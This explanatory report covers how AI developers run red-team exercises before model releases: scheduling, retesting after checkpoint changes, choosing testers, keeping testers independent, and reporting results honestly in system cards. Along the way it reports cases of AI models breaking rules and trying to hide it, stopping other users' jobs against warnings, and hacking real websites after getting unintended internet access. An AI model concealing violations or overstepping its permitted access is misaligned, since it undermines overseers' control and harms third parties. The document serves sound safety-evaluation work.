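# Internal AI red teaming for each major model release: running the programme and reporting its results accurately

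## What a release red team does and what its results can show

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system, with its developer's agreement, to find out how it can fail. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes how the companies that build the most capable models use their own staff and outside specialists to do this before a release, then publish a summary of the findings. The summary appears in the system card, the public document in which a developer describes a released model's testing, risks and safeguards. Some developers call this document a model card or a safety report.

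A red-team exercise is a limited period in which testers try to make a model or product fail in harmful or insecure ways. For example, they might get a chatbot to explain how to commit identity theft, which is a harmful failure, or get an email assistant to pass private messages to a stranger, which is an insecure one. Testers try to get past the model's safeguards, which include anything meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring or access limits. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and it is universal if it works across many requests with little change. Testers reach the model through a surface, which may be the chat product, the interface for software developers, or an agent that can use tools. Most testers are people, but developers also use automated attackers, which are AI systems that write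 attacks, observe the responses and try again.

### From war games to language models

The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for the side that represented the Soviet Union when planners modelled Soviet behaviour, while the blue team represented the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the underlying idea back centuries further, to warfare and religious argument. Computer security adopted it later. In June 1997, the National Security Agency played the red team in a no-notice US Department of Defense exercise with mock cyberattacks. These earlier uses passed down a habit of thinking like an opponent but no fixed procedure, as *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) points out.

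AI developers adopted the term "red teaming" quickly. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". According to CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), President Trump later revoked the order, leaving standards largely to industry and voluntary frameworks.

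### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft has described its red team in more detail than most companies have. It says it set the team up in 2018, though CSO Online dates the launch to 2019. The team first looked for ordinary security holes and for inputs that fooled older machine-learning models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team ran more than 80 operations covering over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Of those products, 45% were applications and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. The team ran 67 operations in 2024, according to the technology news site DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*.

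About three quarters of the products were not bare models, and some of the failures had little to do with AI. In one operation, the team found that an AI video-processing service relied on an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach internal resources. The service's engineers updated the component and isolated it. Microsoft's product teams usually build the remedies for risks the red team finds.

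Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from this work. One is that simple, hand-written attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones. Another is that nobody will ever finish securing these systems, so a developer should aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. A third, that AI red teaming "is not safety benchmarking", matters most for reading a system card.

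### Red teaming and its neighbours

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so anyone can use it to compare two models. But its questions cover only harms that somebody has already thought of. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation that examined a harm existing datasets probably didn't cover. The red team asked whether a persuasive language model, joined to speech software, could run a scam from end to end, and they built a working demonstration.

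This freedom makes results hard to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model has can all change the outcome significantly. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack met a stated definition of success. It depends on the attackers as much as on the model, even though it looks like a benchmark score. Microsoft reports that its researchers have found significant validity gaps in commonly used red-team metrics, and it manages its "systematic measurement" separately from its adversarial testing.

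In practice, red teaming and benchmarking inform each other. Anthropic has described red teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative tests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes this description but notes that automation has blurred the boundary. Many developers will want to keep a regression set of known attacks and rerun it on later versions to see whether old failures have returned. The attacks come from red teaming, but the set becomes much like a private benchmark. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates types of testing by method: "model testing" uses pre-defined prompts, "red teaming" uses adversarial prompting by human testers, and "field testing" looks at realistic use. Automated attackers don't clearly fit any of these definitions.

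Capability evaluations test what a model can do at its best. Evaluators may rewrite their prompts to reduce refusals, because a refusal hides the ability they want to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, gives this example. A red team instead tries to get past the model's refusals. A developer needs both results, since a model that knows nothing useful about a weapon poses little risk there even if it never refuses, while the risk from a knowledgeable model depends on its safeguards. Neither result shows how much a real person would gain from the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* criticises exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, without checking whether anyone could use it.

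In a penetration test, security experts try to break into a computer system. Red teaming overlaps heavily with this, but it starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, with what access and skill, and by what route. Conventional software flaws can usually be reproduced on demand, but the same attack on an AI model "might only work one time out of 100 times", as Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne told CSO Online. Testers therefore have to repeat an attack to learn how often it works.

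A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to outsiders who report flaws. It can attract far more people than a company could hire, but the developer does not decide where they look and may not know how hard they tried, so a month with few reports is difficult to interpret. Open competitions are similar but more concentrated. Participants compete to develop new attacks on models and defences, and NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* describes these competitions as a unique way to assess how secure current systems are.

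### One failure against none

An exercise can produce two kinds of result, which are not equally informative. A finding is a reproduced failure, recorded with its severity and the conditions under which it occurred. It shows that the version tested can fail in that way. A null result means that testers found no failure in all or part of an exercise. It is evidence about the attacks they tried, the effort they spent and the version they tested, but a different team might have found a failure. According to Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, many of the highest-risk failures require specialist knowledge, languages or regional understanding that no single internal team can fully replicate.

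Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a red-team result with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be if the model were unsafe with how probable it would be if the model were safe. Suppose the question is whether a model can produce some dangerous output at all. If the testing procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/ε. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by 100. A null result has a ratio close to 1 however many attempts were made, because testing would probably miss a very rare failure anyway.

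How much a clean result shows about a model's failure rate depends on how rare the failures are. In Kaur's case, 520 test prompts produced no harmful response. That result favours a true failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by nearly 14 to 1, which is strong evidence, but it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only about 1.3 to 1. A clean test can therefore provide good evidence about common failures, and the familiar warning that absence of evidence proves nothing is too sweeping. However, some of the gravest harms may be among the rare failures, where no practical number of test prompts would help much.

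These figures are valid only if the attempts are roughly independent. Kaur counts a hundred messages from an expert as one trial if each message is shaped by the last reply. The attempts must also resemble what people will send to the model after release, or a result with no failures guarantees nothing about deployment.

### From trigger to system card, with an example

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) summarises most red teaming of generative AI in four steps: gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access, invite them to elicit bad behaviour, then use the evidence to reduce it and to test future models. A release programme also needs steps before and after these. Something has to trigger the exercise, and someone has to set its scope and rules before the attacks start. Afterwards, scorers judge the attempts, engineers repair what they can, testers try again, and a person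 with the authority to delay the launch decides whether to go ahead. Somebody then writes the summary for the system card, often from other people's notes.

The release candidate, the version that the developer intends to ship, may not exist until late in the schedule, so testers often begin on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. In an invented example, a developer has six weeks to red team "Model B". Its staff list 20 combinations of harm area and surface, such as fraud through the chat product or data theft through an agent with tools, but test only 14 of them.

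| Model B: state of testing at release | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Tested on the final version | 3 |
| Tested only on an earlier checkpoint | 11 |
| Not tested | 6 |
| Total listed | 20 |

In one of the three combinations tested on the final version, 300 attempts produce no success.

Coverage here means how much of a stated set of risks, surfaces and conditions the team tested. It doesn't mean the share of all possible failures, unless someone has estimated that share. The developer could truthfully report 70% coverage of its list, but the team tested only 3 of the 20 items, or 15%, on the version that customers will use. The other 11 results apply to that version only as far as it behaves like the checkpoint, and later training can bring back an old weakness as well as fix one.

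The 300 failed attempts make a success rate as high as 1% unlikely, because at that rate 300 independent attempts would all fail slightly less than 5% of the time. If the attack worked once in 1,000 attempts, though, all 300 would fail about 74% of the time. The team can fairly report "We found no successful attack in 300 attempts on the final version" for that one combination. "Model B resisted our red team" would also cover the other 19 combinations, and these attempts don't support that claim.

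### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University partly had such loose summaries in mind in 2024 when they warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning protection mainly for show. They examined six publicly reported exercises: five on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the one at DEF CON. The exercises often had vague purposes, and some testers with little time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. Specific examples of harmful behaviour were published for only half of the exercises. Testers found problems in all six, but none of the exercises led to a decision to withhold the model.

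That last fact is limited evidence against red teaming, because a developer that repairs what its red team finds has no need to cancel the release, and six cases gathered from news stories and company reports are a small sample. But the developers gave few details, so outsiders often could not tell whether the repairs had worked. The same study found that in every case red teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which is evidence against the idea that it is only a show.

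Feffer and colleagues provide a set of questions to settle before, during and after an exercise. These include which version of the model is under test and with which safeguards, what the threat model is, what would count as success, what resources the testers had, and who is responsible for the fixes. If an exercise has a defined purpose, a stated scope and a full record, readers can see what was tested, although the exercise can still miss problems. Current records in particular fall short of this. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials.

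Good records do not answer every objection to red teaming. An internal team may never recommend blocking a launch, because its employer wants the launch, and an external team that would recommend it usually lacks the power to stop the launch. Careful documentation also does not widen a narrow exercise. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* criticises current efforts for concentrating on technical flaws in models, and *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* argues that red teams should examine the organisation that builds the model and the society that uses it. Model B's developer could answer every question in the bank honestly and still ship with six combinations untested, although its customers would know which six.

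## Deciding which releases need an exercise and when it happens

A company with a popular AI model often makes changes, such as retraining the model, adding a tool, loosening a filter or opening access to more customers. A full red-team exercise for every change would take up all the testers' time, and many changes don't need one. The company therefore needs a rule for deciding which changes do, preferably written before a particular launch depends on the answer.

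### Why old results stop applying

The clearest reason to test again is a jump in capability, because a more capable model can do more harm when its safeguards fail. Such jumps can appear suddenly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how a few days of internal tests on Astra, an upcoming model, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level on its scale.

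A new tool, or a new modality such as speech or images, gives attackers another way to attack the system. A chatbot that gains access to a user's email can leak it, even if the underlying model hasn't changed.

A developer can also change the safeguards without changing the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so an attack that fails on Fable may still work on Mythos. Written instructions can also affect how a model behaves. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's chat site, where it receives safety instructions with each conversation.

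Wider access changes who the attackers are. A few hundred vetted researchers may use a model for months without trouble, but the general public includes people who want to misuse it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with some skill can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

Results also become outdated when the developer has changed nothing, because people keep finding new ways to use and attack models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes any one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later get out of it.

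### How three developers decide

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a framework for the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and each framework has a rule for when a model needs a fresh assessment.

OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching a ..." and whose risks an earlier safeguards report doesn't address. This includes every frontier model it plans to release and significant changes to an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). A minor update, or a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, is covered only if its capabilities rise unexpectedly. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, settles unclear cases. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach.

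Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release. A later version needs another only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the increase could "materially undermine" the company's reasons for accepting the model's risks. Staff compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment, which is sensible because ten small updates can add up to a large change.

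Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on a regular schedule. The company publishes a Risk Report covering its models together every three to six months, whether or not it has just released a model. Between reports, it analyses a new public model separately if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

None of these rules includes a number, so the company that wants to launch also decides what "significantly" or "materially" means. Fixed limits have problems too. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were still improving the tests. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects developers to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold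 technically applies, and to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would prefer them to keep to the thresholds, because a commitment is meant to settle the matter in advance.

Capability alone is too narrow a trigger for a red-team exercise. A new version can be easier to misuse without being much more capable, or better at most things but worse at refusing harmful requests. Mythos 5.1 outperformed its predecessor on most capability tests, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The frameworks also leave out most everyday harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Stolen emails and ordinary fraud fall far below that threshold, so the developer needs a separate rule for them.

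### Sorting updates into tiers

A red-team programme could decide which releases need an exercise by dividing its work much as OpenAI's framework does. Every model the framework covers goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests with warning levels set in advance. If the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include red teaming by human experts.

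| Tier | Typical change | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Full exercise | New model, published weights, first agent product | Develops new attacks across the whole list of harms and surfaces |
| Partial exercise | New tool or modality, changed filter, access for a new group | Develops new attacks where the change matters and reruns old ones elsewhere |
| Regression run | Minor retraining, faster or cheaper version with no new features | Reruns the regression set on every surface |

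The type of change sets the lowest tier allowed for an update, and test results can only move it to a higher tier. Suppose Model B's developer later compresses the model to make it cheaper to run, and plans a regression run. If attacks that used to fail now succeed, the team should open a partial exercise. But if the developer adds an email tool, a good result on the regression set doesn't remove the need for further testing, because the set contains no attacks written for that tool.

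The developer should also count all changes since the last full exercise, as Google DeepMind does with its assessments, and set a maximum age for results, perhaps six months. Someone outside the launch team should assign each release's tier, because the launch team has an incentive to call an update minor.

### Six weeks, counted backwards

Model B is a new model, so it gets a full exercise. The developer has 42 days, and the number the attackers get is easiest to work out by counting back from release day.

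| Days before release | Work | Length in days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | Sign-off | 2 |
| 5 to 3 | Final drafting for the system card | 3 |
| 10 to 6 | Retest | 5 |
| 17 to 11 | Fixes | 7 |
| 21 to 18 | Triage | 4 |
| 37 to 22 | Attack period | 16 |
| 42 to 38 | Access | 5 |

In a six-week exercise, the attackers get 16 days. Staff spend the first five days setting up accounts, logging and working copies of the tools that customers will have. The team has to triage the reported failures, by reproducing them and ranking them by severity, before engineers know what to fix. Three days are enough for drafting only if testers have kept usable notes throughout. Sign-off needs its own days because the person responsible must have time to read the results and still be able to move the launch.

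Seven days is probably too short for fixes. A new filter rule may take an afternoon, but a problem in training can take far longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, where a model learns by trial and reward, for its pre-release models. The pause lasted several weeks while the company built a new monitor for those environments.

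Delays tend to reduce testing time, since the release date is the one people least want to move. If access takes ten days instead of five, the attack period shrinks from 16 days to 11. If the fixes run five days late, no time is left for the retest.

### When the model changes after the test

Model B's testers attack 14 combinations of harm and surface on the checkpoint that exists when the attack period begins. Engineers then train the model further, partly to fix problems the testers found, and deliver the release candidate ten days before launch. Checkpoint drift is the change in behaviour between the tested version and the shipped one.

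The five days of retesting would cover about four combinations at the pace of the attack period. The team also has to check the individual fixes, so it completes only three, and the results for the other 11 of the 14 still come from the older checkpoint. Retesting all 14 at the original pace would take 16 days and delay the launch by 11 days. The developer could instead ship the older checkpoint, but it still has the unrepaired failures.

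How much this matters depends on how much the model changed. Anthropic gives an example in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it shared with a limited group in 2026. In rare cases, earlier versions broke rules and then tried to hide it. Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response and found no clear case of such concealment in the final version. This change was an improvement, but it shows that versions of one model can differ in the behaviour testers care about.

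With time for three combinations, the team should start with those where failure would do the most damage. Among these, it should favour the ones that the later training was most likely to affect, and the ones where safety depends on the model's own refusals, which may shift when the checkpoint changes, unlike a separate filter that checks users' requests. For Model B, data theft through an agent with tools would probably come before fraud through the chat product, since an agent can act on a mistake before anyone reads its answer. The team should also consider whether to test one of the six untested combinations instead, since it may be better to rely on old evidence about a moderate harm than to have no evidence about a severe one.

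For the remaining 11 combinations, the team can do a quick check by repeating 50 randomly chosen old attempts on the final version. If all 50 end as they did before, it is unlikely that more than about 6% of outcomes have changed, because a change that large would produce 50 matches less than 5% of the time. The team should also repeat the attempts on the old checkpoint to see how much outcomes vary when the model hasn't changed. Fifty attempts allow only four or five per combination, though, so one combination could get much worse without the sample showing it.

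### Use inside the company

Employees usually get a new model before customers do, and may use it through tools with fewer restrictions. Some models never reach customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model apparently more powerful than its Mythos models. A programme that tests models only as a public launch approaches would never test Model 2.

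Anthropic now holds a formal review before using such a model internally. Its August 2026 Risk Report describes the process, which Mowshowitz welcomes in his commentary. For Model 2, Anthropic first allowed limited use in settings with better controls. But the review is much shorter than later ones, consists mostly of discussions among key staff, and relies mostly or entirely on evidence from older checkpoints. Mowshowitz notes that if internal use is the biggest danger, the main review should arguably come before it.

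The history of Mythos Preview supports that argument. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. For example, when a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. Its automated audits did not imitate well the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents occurred.

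An internal exercise therefore needs its own list of surfaces to test, starting with coding agents that hold employees' permissions. The list should also include contractor use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a large volume of this use went without a safeguard the company relies on elsewhere. Testers also have to contain the test. Mowshowitz recounts that one of Anthropic's evaluations gave models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that in three incidents a model hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

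The frameworks are weaker on internal deployment than on public releases. OpenAI covers internal agents if they substantially advance the frontier. Google DeepMind requires remaining risk to be acceptable before "high-risk internal deployment" for dangers linked to AI research and misalignment, but only before external release for misuse. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. By then employees may have used the model for weeks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers whether outside safety tests had come before broad internal use. They reported that some tests came before it, some came after, and in one case only the tests in certain areas came first.

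Model B's developer could treat the first day of staff use as a small release. It would spend a few days attacking the internal coding agent, then run a pilot with one or two teams before allowing wider use. If employees want the model before the six-week window opens, this work also has to happen before the window.

### Pressure to shorten the test

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months in the past. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper also criticised the company for testing earlier checkpoints instead of the models it released.

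OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models. The efficiency argument is reasonable for known attacks, which a computer can run overnight. It is less convincing for attacks that people discover only after weeks of working with a system, although the two-month example is one tester's account. The claim about checkpoints may have been true of those models, but Mythos Preview shows why a developer should measure and publish the difference.

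The same month, OpenAI published the current version of its framework, which cites more frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated evaluations, with occasional deep dives to check them. Fast tests can reveal cause for concern, as the Astra evaluations did within days, but finding nothing in a few days is much weaker evidence.

A model can still change in the days before launch. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how selected customers get pre-production models only days before the public does, and how their feedback shapes the version that ships. This is useful product testing, but it leaves a red team almost no time to test any resulting changes.

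It is hard to tell whether testers generally have more time now than in 2025. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects published figures on how long outside evaluators had access, and notes that many models had outside tests of undisclosed length. An AI model compiled most of the list, with human spot checks, so the list is a weak source for exact durations. Developers could settle the question by publishing when testers gained and lost access to each checkpoint.

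### Testing all the time

When the testing window is short, a developer can start testing long before it opens. Engineers can change a model's training more easily in the middle of development than ten days before launch. Google DeepMind checks for capability changes on various checkpoints after post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. Amazon and the testing company Chatterbox have published a paper on testing Amazon's Nova models during development.

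Outside testers can also work with a developer on testing that is not tied to a single launch, as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did with OpenAI. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the institute had been attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse since May, with access to unreleased safeguard prototypes and to model versions that did not refuse. The institute submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes. Testers who stay with a system for months can learn how its safeguards work together and can attack a fix soon after engineers make it.

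Continuous testing has its own weaknesses. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview throughout post-training and was still surprised by what happened in internal use, because testing more often does not make the test conditions more realistic. If engineers use each round of attacks to improve the model, it may learn to resist those attacks without becoming much safer against others. When the model changes every week, no single set of results describes the version that customers get.

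A fixed exercise before release solves that last problem and gives someone a date on which to say no to the release. Model B's developer would do best to test checkpoints throughout training, hold back some attacks that engineers never see, and freeze the model before the final attack period. If the model changed after that, the developer would have to decide which combinations to retest and whether to move the launch.

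## Choosing and organising the people who attack

Once a developer knows that a release needs an exercise and how many days are available, it must choose who will attack. Model B's testers have 16 days to cover 14 combinations of harm and surface, so they have little time to learn a new subject. If nobody on the team speaks Hindi, the exercise will probably produce no evidence about how the model behaves in Hindi.

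### The jobs to fill

The lead divides the list of harms among the testers and reassigns people when an attack looks promising. Testers under time pressure tend to stay with attacks that already work, so the lead may be the only person who notices that nobody has tested for data theft in a week.

Security specialists also examine the system around the model, including permissions, stored passwords and outdated software. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes how Google's AI red team works with the company's conventional red team. Some attacks on AI first require access to an internal system, which the conventional team can help the AI specialists get. A tester who only types into a chat window would not find these attacks.

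Subject experts can tell whether a dangerous-looking answer would work. A generalist may worry about a confidently written recipe that a chemist knows would fail, or miss a dull sentence that solves the hardest step. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, expect this judgement to get harder, because judging a more capable model's answers takes more knowledge.

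Speakers of the product's languages find failures that are lost in translation, such as a local stereotype or a coded insult. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge on cultural bias that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and a Singapore government agency ran across nine countries and languages in late 2024. The challenge gave the organisers data for new benchmarks.

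Tool engineers build the fake inboxes, shops and file stores that testers need when attacking an agent, and write the scripts that repeat an attack a hundred times. They are likely to catch failures that depend on what a tool returns, which may not be visible in the conversation.

Graders decide whether each attempt met the definition of success. Attackers shouldn't grade their own work, since someone who has spent two days on an attack wants it to count as a success. A separate grader may also spot a success that the attacker dismissed.

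Someone has to be responsible for recording what the team tried, on which version and under which instructions. Google's red team must keep a detailed activity log of each exercise. Auditors can check the log, which helps protect testers and live systems. Defenders can use it to tell the exercise from a real attack, and both sides can review it afterwards to see what the defenders missed. The log can also preserve failed attempts, which a system card needs and which testers are less likely to write up. Without a log, Model B's developer could say only that its testers made many attempts, instead of giving the figure of 300.

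A small team can give several of these jobs to one person, but no attacker should be the only grader of an attack, and nobody from the product team should own the record.

### Independence inside the company

An internal red team works for the company whose launch it might delay. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Testing often began only after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release, when any serious finding threatened the schedule. One tester's boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another team's leaders at first saw promotional value in its fake disaster stories, but after the team paused the sensors of an AI weather-prediction system, they became furious and ordered it to stop attacking.

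Both testers worked for outside firms that sell red teaming, so hiring contractors does not remove the pressure. The study can't show how common such pressure is, because the sample is small, participants helped to recruit one another, and more than half had under a year's experience. But the interviews do show ways a test can lose its independence, and a developer can write rules against each one.

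The reporting line comes first. The red-team lead should report to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch date, such as a head of risk. The lead should also be able to speak directly to the person who signs off the release. These arrangements help less if the head of product still sets the team's budget.

The people who built a safeguard should not be the only ones who attack it, because they will probably try the attacks they designed it to stop. Similarly, one researcher interviewed by Ren and colleagues said that testers who know how developers trained a model look for bugs along the same lines and become less creative. But testers who have no contact with the engineers can spend days working out what an engineer could have told them in an hour. A developer with enough people could give some testers full details of the safeguards and give the rest only what a customer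 would see.

Someone must be able to stop a test immediately if it reaches real customer data, disrupts a live service or harms a tester. The lead and an on-call security engineer could both have this power. A product manager who wants to stop a test for any other reason should have to ask in writing, and the person who signs off the release should decide. The record should show how far a stopped test got and why it was stopped, because readers may otherwise mistake it for a failed attack.

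Engineers often have good reasons to dispute a finding. They should be able to attach a comment or ask for a second person to grade the finding, but not change the original entry. If someone lowers a finding's severity from high to medium, the record should show both ratings and who made the change.

Incentives can undermine all of these rules. If managers judge a red team by its number of findings, it will collect easy ones, and if the team needs the product engineers' goodwill for the next exercise, it may lower its severity ratings. Seniority also matters, because an intern is in a poor position to insist that a finding is severe, whatever the formal reporting lines. In one project that Ren and colleagues describe, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

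### Staff, contractors, experts and bounty hunters

| Testers | Cost | Secrecy | Continuity | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | High, whether or not a release is due | Easiest to protect | Remember past releases, but may repeat old habits | Early checkpoints and internal tools |
| Contractors | By the project, so the team can grow quickly | Depends on contracts | Often leave between releases | What the contract allows |
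| Invited experts | High hourly rates for few hours | Depends on confidentiality agreements | Depends on their other work | Often the unreleased model, for one subject |
| Bounty participants | Mostly per valid report | Weakest before launch | Unpredictable | Usually the public product |

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, found exercises that paid from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours of expert work.

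Permanent staff can start earliest and can test things that the company wouldn't show anyone else. However, Kennedy and colleagues summarise critics' objections that in-house teams know too much about the system, use the developer's own categories of harm and lack diversity. Public events can reach people whom a company would not otherwise hire. In autumn 2024, 457 people enrolled in an online exercise open to any adult living in the United States, and the organisers chose the team for a later in-person event from the 30 highest scorers. A developer could similarly run a public challenge on a released model and invite the best participants to test the next one in confidence. High scores would be only a rough guide to how well someone could test for risks such as biological weapons. One of the 2024 tasks, for example, was to make a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

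Model B's developer would probably want permanent staff to lead the exercise, build the tools and keep the record. It could invite experts to test for the two or three most serious harms and hire contractors to test in languages its staff don't speak. A bounty would be most useful after launch, when secrecy matters less.

### How OpenAI chooses and equips outside testers

Ahmad and colleagues describe OpenAI's method as it stood in November 2024. Staff start from their open questions about a new model and the threat models that seem most relevant, then look for people who can investigate them. For GPT-4, the company prioritised natural science, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, experience with misinformation and biased images mattered more. The right mix may also depend on testers' education, age, gender, location and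 languages. OpenAI's staff generally set the first priorities because they have seen the early results, and outside testers then narrow or widen them.

The company also has to choose which version of the model to give testers. A model without safeguards reveals the underlying risk early enough to influence training, but it is harder to use and behaves unlike the eventual product. Adding some safeguards lets testers check the model's refusals. A later version may also have filters around the model, though it can still lack the monitoring and account bans that operate after launch. Only the released product has every safeguard, and by then the public is already using it. Most of Model B's results come from versions with only some of the safeguards, so its record should state which ones were on for each test.

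OpenAI's instructions to testers may describe the model, its existing safeguards, the priority risks and how to document results. Testers looking for unknown risks often get open-ended instructions, while more structured tests have subjects and threat models set in advance. Some testers use the programming interface, which suits scripted attacks. Others use the product itself or a platform that shows several answers side by side. They usually write up each finding in a set format that includes the conversation, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for it.

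Outside testers have found important problems this way. In tests of GPT-4o's speech features, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and OpenAI used the testers' data to build safeguards and automated checks. But Ahmad and colleagues work for OpenAI and don't compare its method with any other, so such cases show that outsiders are useful but not that this is the best way to choose them. They also acknowledge that the work is expensive, that a newly discovered jailbreak could leak, and that early access may give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

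### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

On 27 July 2026, Microsoft announced a broader scheme, the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). It makes gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. Some study how people can attack or abuse AI systems, and others study how AI can help defenders. The University of Washington received $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026), and NYU (2026) reports the same sum for its Alignment Research Group. Microsoft is also building a network of specialists who can join its own exercises when its staff lack a particular language, cultural background or technical skill.

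The gifts are unrestricted, which protects the researchers' independence but also means that no lab is obliged to test a Microsoft model before a launch. At $200 an hour, the rate in the best-paid exercise above, $25,000 would buy 125 hours of expert testing. The specialist network is closer to what a release programme needs, but Microsoft's announcement doesn't include its size, its pay or how early its members will see a model. Those terms will determine whether EXTRA changes what Microsoft finds before a release or mainly supports research that might help later.

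### How the brief changes the result

Instructions shape how even a well-chosen team approaches an exercise. In psychology, a framing effect occurs when the way someone presents a problem changes how people respond to it. Feffer, who led the 2024 study that warned of "security theater", and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Google looked for a similar effect in red teaming.

They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, choice of subject, worked examples and definitions of harm. Some testers were told little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others received a detailed list of harms with criteria for each.

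The experiment used five real sets of instructions written for people, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. An AI model rewrote each set for three areas of harm: physical harm, psychological harm, and harm to autonomy, which includes misuse of intellectual property. It wrote each at three levels of detail, from the broad area down to one specific harm, which produced 45 versions. An automated attacker then wrote 100 attacks from each version and used them on five models with public weights, for 22,500 attacks. After the researchers discarded failed responses, 20,812 remained. A separate AI model scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

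| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad area of harm | 18.3% |
| Narrower category | 16.1% |
| One specific harm | 17.3% |
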